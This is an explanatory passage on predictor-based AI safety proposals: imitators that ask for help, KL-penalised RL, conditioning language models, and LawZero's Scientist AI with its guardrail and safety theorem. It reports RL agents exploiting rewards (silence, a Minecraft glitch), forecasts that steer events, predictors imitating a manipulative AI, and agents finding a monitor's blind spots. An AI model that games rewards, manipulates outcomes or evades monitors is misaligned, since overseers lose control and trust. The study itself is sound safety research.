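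As long as the demonstrator's real policy is among those the imitator has kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without asking for help than the demonstrator would be to choose it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove a safety guarantee, which limits how likely an event can become with the imitator in control if it would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control. They also prove that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time. Their result does not assume that the task can restart, as earlier theory such as Ross and Bagnell's did.

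The researchers illustrated the method with a simulated travel agency. The imitator had to learn how an employee chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 possible policies. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their taste. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations, or about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

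The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator's real policy is on the original list and developers set the threshold for dropping policies low enough to keep it. The demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator queries them, and they may be needed most in an emergency, when there is least time to wait for an answer. Nobody has yet found a practical way to apply the method to large neural networks.

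These proposals need prediction to supply only as much skill as the demonstrator has, or less if a person can fill the gaps. Prediction could plausibly do this for short tasks with many good recordings, such as driving in ordinary traffic or playing Pokémon at an average level. Imitating a scientist over several years is much less plausible, because it would require long-term learning of a kind that Byrnes doubts a frozen network can copy. An imitator can outperform the people it learns from, but in the chess experiments it did so by avoiding their random mistakes, not by finding new ideas.

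### Adding rewards to an imitator

Developers who want more than imitation often train an imitator further with RL and add a KL penalty to keep it from changing too much, as in VPT and Dreamer 4. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that this gives less protection than it seems to, because the penalty measures how far the policy moves from the imitator, not from the people it imitates.

Suppose people never behave in a certain way, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. If RL makes the policy behave that way every time, the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is ln 22,000, or about 10, but its divergence from actual human behavior is infinite.

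The theory concerns an ideal predictor that weights every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, with shorter programs weighted more. One of these programs imitates people until something new happens and then maximises the reward. Until then, it fits the data as well as a program that always imitates people, so the predictor can't rule it out. RL can therefore produce a policy that behaves this way, at a total penalty roughly equal to how much longer this program is than the one that always imitates people.

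That length may be short if the reward and the new event are both simple to describe. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their result applies even if the people in the data would never maximise the reward in that way.

They also tested a less extreme version of the problem with Mixtral, a base language model. In a written conversation, one copy of the model played a student, and an RL agent based on another copy played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and the researchers limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 over the conversation.

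With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence at the start used much of the agent's allowance, but staying silent used almost none of it. With the limit of 10, the agent switched to silence only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behaviour, it chose the base model over the agent in 89% of cases with the limit of 20 and 85% with the limit of 10.

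With the same total allowance, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones under the lower limit, and more frequent under the higher limit. A small average penalty per token can therefore hide a large change in behaviour.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theory's explanation for simple behaviour is that policies earning nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, but silence is simple for a different reason. The penalty can still be useful, since it helped VPT's agent keep its skills in Minecraft. But that agent also exploited the crafting-table glitch, so a penalty that preserves useful skills can still allow behaviour that developers don't want.

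Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the imitator that asks for help. If the demonstrator's real policy is among those the imitator has kept, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, so the penalty for taking that action is infinite. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and this remedy also needs a practical version of the imitator.

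### Asking what capable people would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to get more from a predictor without rewarding it for outcomes. The paper treats a language model as a model of the world that predicts which text would end up in its training data. Users *condition* the model by giving it some observations, such as the heading of a research report, and it predicts what would most likely follow.

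Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to continue a document called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that no single solution exists, a claim probably found in most articles with that title. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote in its introduction that the report would give a full solution. It did not provide one, but the new heading changed what it attempted.

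Conditioning could in principle produce better work than plain imitation, because users can describe better circumstances than any that exist. They might ask what a team of excellent researchers would publish after several more years of work, or what people would write in a world where AI companies cooperated more closely. Developers already condition models in simple ways, such as by asking the StarCraft agents and π0.7 for the best behaviour in the recordings. Hubinger and colleagues hope to go further and obtain work that nobody has done.

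"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that conditioning is probably safe, at best, only up to the level of skill that some conceivable person or group could achieve. Work above that level would most likely come from an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would probably have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have been played by a program. GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI by saying that an AI had written it.

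A predictive model is dangerous if it predicts the output of an AI that tries to manipulate its readers. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and could fake whatever observations the user describes. Suppose it also assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will solve the alignment problem within a year. If the user asks for a solution published next year, the model will assign 100 times as much probability to the AI having written it as to people having written it. The answer could do harm even if the model isn't especially intelligent, just as a person doing their best to imitate such an AI could be dangerous.

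Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make human authors more likely:

- Users could describe a world in which a disaster has stopped AI development but left safety researchers able to work. This doesn't help if the model thinks a dangerous AI already exists.
- Developers could train only on data from before AI systems wrote much text. The model would then miss everything people have learned since.
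- Developers could remove AI-written text from newer data. They would have to remove all of it, and an AI could still influence what people write.
- Users could divide a large problem into many smaller questions, each of which people could plausibly answer soon. But they couldn't safely give the model its earlier answers to build on, because a year's research appearing overnight would suggest that an AI had done it.

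The risk also accumulates over many separate questions. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malicious AI, users should expect about one such answer in every hundred. The safest option is to ask only for work that people could plausibly do and that the model can produce.

The proposal also assumes that pretraining produces a predictor and not an agent pretending to be one. Hubinger and colleagues consider this relatively likely because prediction is a simple objective, but they want tools for inspecting the model's internals to confirm it.

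Conditioning requires far more predictive skill than giving advice on familiar problems or imitating everyday work. To predict what a team would write after five years of research, a model has to work out much of what the team would discover. Current evidence gives little reason to expect this ability from passive training alone. Kang and colleagues' video models, for example, failed outside the range of their training data. Writing out long chains of reasoning could help a language model go further, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that users would then have to trust whichever reasoner the model was predicting at each step.

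Training a more capable predictor may also make it harder to keep the model from predicting what an AI would write. Developers such as the Alice AI Team now add AI agents' trajectories to pretraining because these data improve the model's skill. The filtering approach would remove such data. Qin and colleagues tested base models on logs that began with three steps taken by another AI, so some of the skill they measured may have come from predicting what an AI agent, rather than a person, would do next.

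## Scientist AI and the case for a predictor without goals

A language model predicts what someone would write, so a user who asks it for a solution may get what a malicious AI would write. Scientist AI is a proposed predictor that people could ask whether a statement is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a safer path than the general-purpose agents that AI companies are building. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far and a formal argument for the predictor's safety.

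*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the actions available to a system. LawZero wants to build a very intelligent predictor with no goals of its own and few affordances. The paper compares this predictor to the laws of physics, which determine how an apple falls regardless of the outcome for the person underneath.

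### Separating what people said from what is true

The developers start by rewriting the training data, a step LawZero calls *contextualisation*. Most text becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is a true record of a false claim. The developers enter only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts. If web pages claiming that the Earth is flat became common, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make it. Bengio and colleagues say what the rewriting must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

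The predictor, Q, receives a statement y and some context x, and estimates the probability that y is true. Its training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating on all the data D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D).

The reasoner initially gives more weight to explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can compute the exact posterior, so the network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it doesn't depend on the effects an answer would have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

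Much of what people want to know never appears in the data as a plain fact. Historians have many claims about a king's motives but no measurements of them. To help the predictor learn about such things, a second network, the *explainer*, proposes statements that could account for a record. If the record is that someone wrote X, one of the proposed statements must be "X is true". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training favours probabilities that explain the data well. Users can then ask whether X is true, even if the data contain only claims about it.

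This works only if the predictor learns to interpret "X is true" literally. It might instead learn that the phrase means "most experts would agree with X", which would also explain much of what people write. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning because a single fact can explain records in many languages and fields, and must also fit the measurements. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, and Bengio (2025) named the risk that the meanings of such statements could drift.

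The network may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Bengio accepts this, but argues that with enough data and computing power, the network's confident answers will be trustworthy. A monitor could then be useful even if it sometimes output "unknown" when it had the information to answer.

### Keeping consequences out of training

*Consequence invariance* means that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its released answers. This rules out RL based on real-world results and rewards based on predicted results. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the network by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. The predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, because training penalises it for departing from the posterior, not for causing an outcome.

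Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Events that follow the predictor's answers may enter the dataset for a later run as ordinary records, so those answers can influence what it learns later. The requirement applies to the company as well as the training program. If managers dropped one version because customers got poor results and kept another, they would be selecting predictors by their consequences.

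Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version based on symmetry, in which training must treat two possible futures alike if they are equally likely beforehand and differ only by a relabelling. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and forecasts influence its movement. If the forecast probability of a move to the right is anywhere between 25% and 75%, the forecast makes itself accurate.

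A predictor could exploit this to steer the marker towards +5. At both +3 and −3, it would push the marker right by forecasting a move to the right with more than 50% probability. But if left and right are interchangeable, a push to the right at +3 has to come with an equal push to the left at −3. A predictor with this symmetry therefore can't steer towards +5 from everywhere. It could still steer towards 0, which stays in place when left and right swap.

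The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. They also say this requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### Forecasts that influence events

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of failure would frighten depositors, so if the published forecast is q, the chance of failure becomes

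p = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When a forecast can't influence the event, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the bank, this is no longer true:

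| Published forecast | Chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. A system that learned from these scores would publish 0% or 100% because either forecast makes the outcome easier to predict by helping to save or ruin the bank. It could learn to manipulate events even if no one gave it a goal beyond accuracy.

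In Scientist AI, training does not score a forecast by what happened after its release. The predictor instead learns to answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 20%, or 70%. When a user wants a forecast, the scaffold looks for a number that would remain accurate after publication:

q = Q(failure | context, do(publish q)).

The "do" marks publication as an intervention, as in Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion. Publication can change later events, but it is not evidence about the bank's past.

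Some questions have several answers that would prove accurate once people reacted to them. If a low forecast of a bank's failure calms depositors and a high one starts a run, 5% and 95% might both prove accurate, and the choice between them would largely decide whether the bank fails. The scaffold has to choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. For other questions, every forecast changes the outcome enough to make itself inaccurate. A warning of a traffic jam may send drivers elsewhere and prevent the jam, while a forecast of clear roads may cause one. The scaffold then looks for the forecast with the smallest gap between the stated probability and the probability after people react.

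Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions is still an open problem. Ordinary records contain few examples of how people react to this system's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the result, and adding the outcomes to the training data. The predictor would then need some data from deliberate experiments to learn about its own influence.

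### One question through the whole system

Suppose a user asks whether the bank will fail this year, and the answer will be public. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow LawZero's design:

1. The training data already record that the bank's chief executive called it sound and that an analyst disagreed. Both are communication acts, so neither claim counts as a fact.
2. The explainer proposes the statement "the bank's losses exceed its reserves". The predictor gives this a 10% probability. It estimates a 55% chance of failure if the statement is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The average is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%, if the system publishes nothing.
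3. The scaffold asks how different published forecasts would change this, and finds that only 50% would be accurate.
4. The *guardrail* asks the predictor whether publishing would cause harm. People have listed bank failure as a harm, so the guardrail compares its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without publication. The increase is ln(0.5 / 0.5) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 2.2.
5. The developers have set the limit at 1, so the scaffold withholds the forecast.

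When the scaffold releases an answer, it can also show the explainer's statements so the user can inspect the reasoning. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan spanning many answers harder to carry out.

The guardrail is designed on the assumption that saying nothing is safe, but in this case silence might alarm depositors who knew how the system worked. The guardrail also checks only for the harms on its list, so it could protect the bank at the expense of a customer who would have moved their savings.

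### What the safety theorem proves

Training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if nobody rewards it for causing harm. For a chosen harm, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

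1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error.
2. In each band, find what share of randomly initialised networks is dangerous. Call the largest share R.
3. Call the most that training can multiply this share in any band C.
4. The chance of having a dangerous predictor at any given step of training is then at most C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof just averages over the bands, so the theorem is only as reassuring as the argument that R and C are small.

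The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 dangerous turns each. To let this happen, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

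They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of networks shared a single misconception that made them underrate the risk of all these turns, R would be at least 1%.

The case for a small C is that training never rewards these mistakes for their consequences. In his talk, Bengio used Go to show that coordinated success is unlikely to happen by chance. If one move in 100 is good, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row. But AlphaGo's first network learned to play well by predicting human moves, without any reward for winning, so prediction can teach coordinated behaviour when the recordings contain it. LawZero responds that its predictor learns to explain what people do without adopting their goals, which again depends on contextualisation working as planned.

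In practice, researchers can't compute either R or C directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate many of them and count the dangerous ones with low error. They could instead search for dangerous predictors at the error levels that training reaches. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

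The wider safety argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer events, and that the guardrail would be safe with a perfect predictor. The second assumption may not hold, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out:

- people who misuse an honest predictor
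- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- questions designed to fool the system
- several predictors interacting
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor

It also measures danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data give no sign of that hazard.

### What the predictor could do without practice

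Forecasting is probably the use that needs the least practice. Records contain many past questions with known answers, and a weather forecaster can learn without changing the weather. Researchers can also test the predictor on past events left out of its training data. The main exception is forecasts that influence events, for which ordinary records are less informative.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also proposes using the system to generate hypotheses in fields such as medicine and climate research. The explainer can suggest a hypothesis, and the predictor can estimate how well it fits the recorded evidence. But if two theories fit equally well, the predictor averages their predictions, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain. Suppose a drug helps 90% of patients according to one theory and 10% according to the other. The predictor would give a new patient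 a 50% chance of benefiting, and would have no drive to find out which theory is right. Bengio calls it a theoretical scientist rather than an experimental one.

A system can learn what causes what without acting, because it can learn from recordings of other people's experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues showed. Some critics go further and say that a system has to act to learn this, but that is true only for questions that nobody has tested. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument assumes that the data become informative enough about how the world works, which in many fields means that someone has to keep doing experiments.

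As with Karnofsky's tools, people could run the experiments the system suggests, and the predictor could use the results as context for its next answers. Bengio and colleagues similarly let the scaffold search databases and run simulations, if the aim is to improve the prediction and the results don't train the predictor to steer events.

That may be enough for an occasional experiment, but a long research project requires more. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that AI systems for biomedical research need to learn over time from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next round. These systems are called "AI Scientists", but they do what Scientist AI's predictor is designed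 to avoid. The predictor could read the results of each round, but its weights would stay the same until the next training run. Byrnes's doubts about how far notes can replace changes to the weights apply here too.

Monitoring other AI systems falls between forecasting and experimenting. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely consequences before anyone installs it. Records of earlier patches and failures are useful training data for this, and the predictor doesn't have to be able to write the patch itself. But serious accidents are rare in such records, and a new agent may do things that no earlier agent has tried.

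An uncertain monitor can block the action, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. This works only if the monitor recognises its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough training, but they assume that the predictor approaches the posterior on the kinds of question it will receive. An agent looking for a harmful action that the monitor would approve might find the rare cases where the monitor is overconfident. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

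Long tasks in the physical world probably need the most practice. Robots became faster and more reliable by learning from the results of their own actions, but Bengio and colleagues say training the predictor this way would fall outside their safety argument. The predictor could instead learn from recordings of another system's practice, as π0.7 did. Blocking an action is also less useful as a safeguard during long physical tasks, because a car can't safely stop deciding halfway through a turn.

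### Results and the cost of building it

The safety paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's listed publications include no results from a working prototype. LawZero's experimental paper tests existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect this and infer that it is being trained. The result is relevant to LawZero's reasons for distrusting current models, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

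LawZero has raised about $35 million from donors and would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and test the main components at scale.

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would work as well in practice as on paper, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. He also asked why AI companies weren't investing in it if, as Bengio believes, it could make models more capable. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The July paper includes the mathematics, but showing that the approach makes models more capable would require a trained system.

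Fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data would test the approach with less compute than training the full design, which starts from a randomly initialised network. Bengio and colleagues say that this could provide evidence about honesty and reasoning. But a fine-tuned model would already have learned to imitate people, so a good result would not show that the full design can match current models when trained from scratch.

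### How small the step to an agent is

A short scaffold could turn the predictor into an agent. For each available action a, it would ask how likely the goal is if the system takes that action,

Q(goal | situation, do(a)),

and then carry out the action with the highest probability. V-JEPA 2 chooses a robot arm's movements in a similar way.

A second route is to imitate a language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle reproduce such a model's next-token predictions by estimating how likely each token is to come next in a text. Base models can already act as coding agents with a simple scaffold, so a good enough Scientist AI could presumably do the same.

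LawZero accepts that a system built around the predictor may be an agent. It claims that the goals would then be in code that people can read and audit, while the predictor itself would have none. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting users ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. A user could not, for example, ask how an expert chemist would make a drug. This rule would make it harder to use the predictor as a language model, but a strict version would also block many useful forecasts, since elections and bank runs depend on what people do. The rule would not restrict a developer who controls the scaffold.

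In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the objection that the predictor would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that it could be converted and said LawZero plans to do so because people want agents. The planned agent would look for actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio hopes to extend the safety guarantees to this agent with similar mathematics.

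Bengio sees a danger in letting an agent search too hard for actions that score well. Suppose the predictor greatly overrates one action in 1,000. A person who considers five actions will rarely come across such a mistake, but a scaffold that compares 10,000 will find about ten and, like Q-learning in the Atari games, will tend to pick one of them. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject questions it can't judge. This helps only if those estimates are reliable for unusual actions.

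A goal may be dangerous even if everyone can read it. Given a goal such as curing a disease, the scaffold could favour plans that gain power, as reward-maximising policies tend to, even if the predictor has no hidden goal. The guardrail would have to stop such plans, so its definition of harm would matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues say that writing a definition that holds up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that their theorem doesn't need a perfect definition, because it covers only the predictor. It doesn't cover an agent that searches for the best plan its guardrail allows, which would put this pressure on the definition. LawZero describes agentic versions as a subject of current research.
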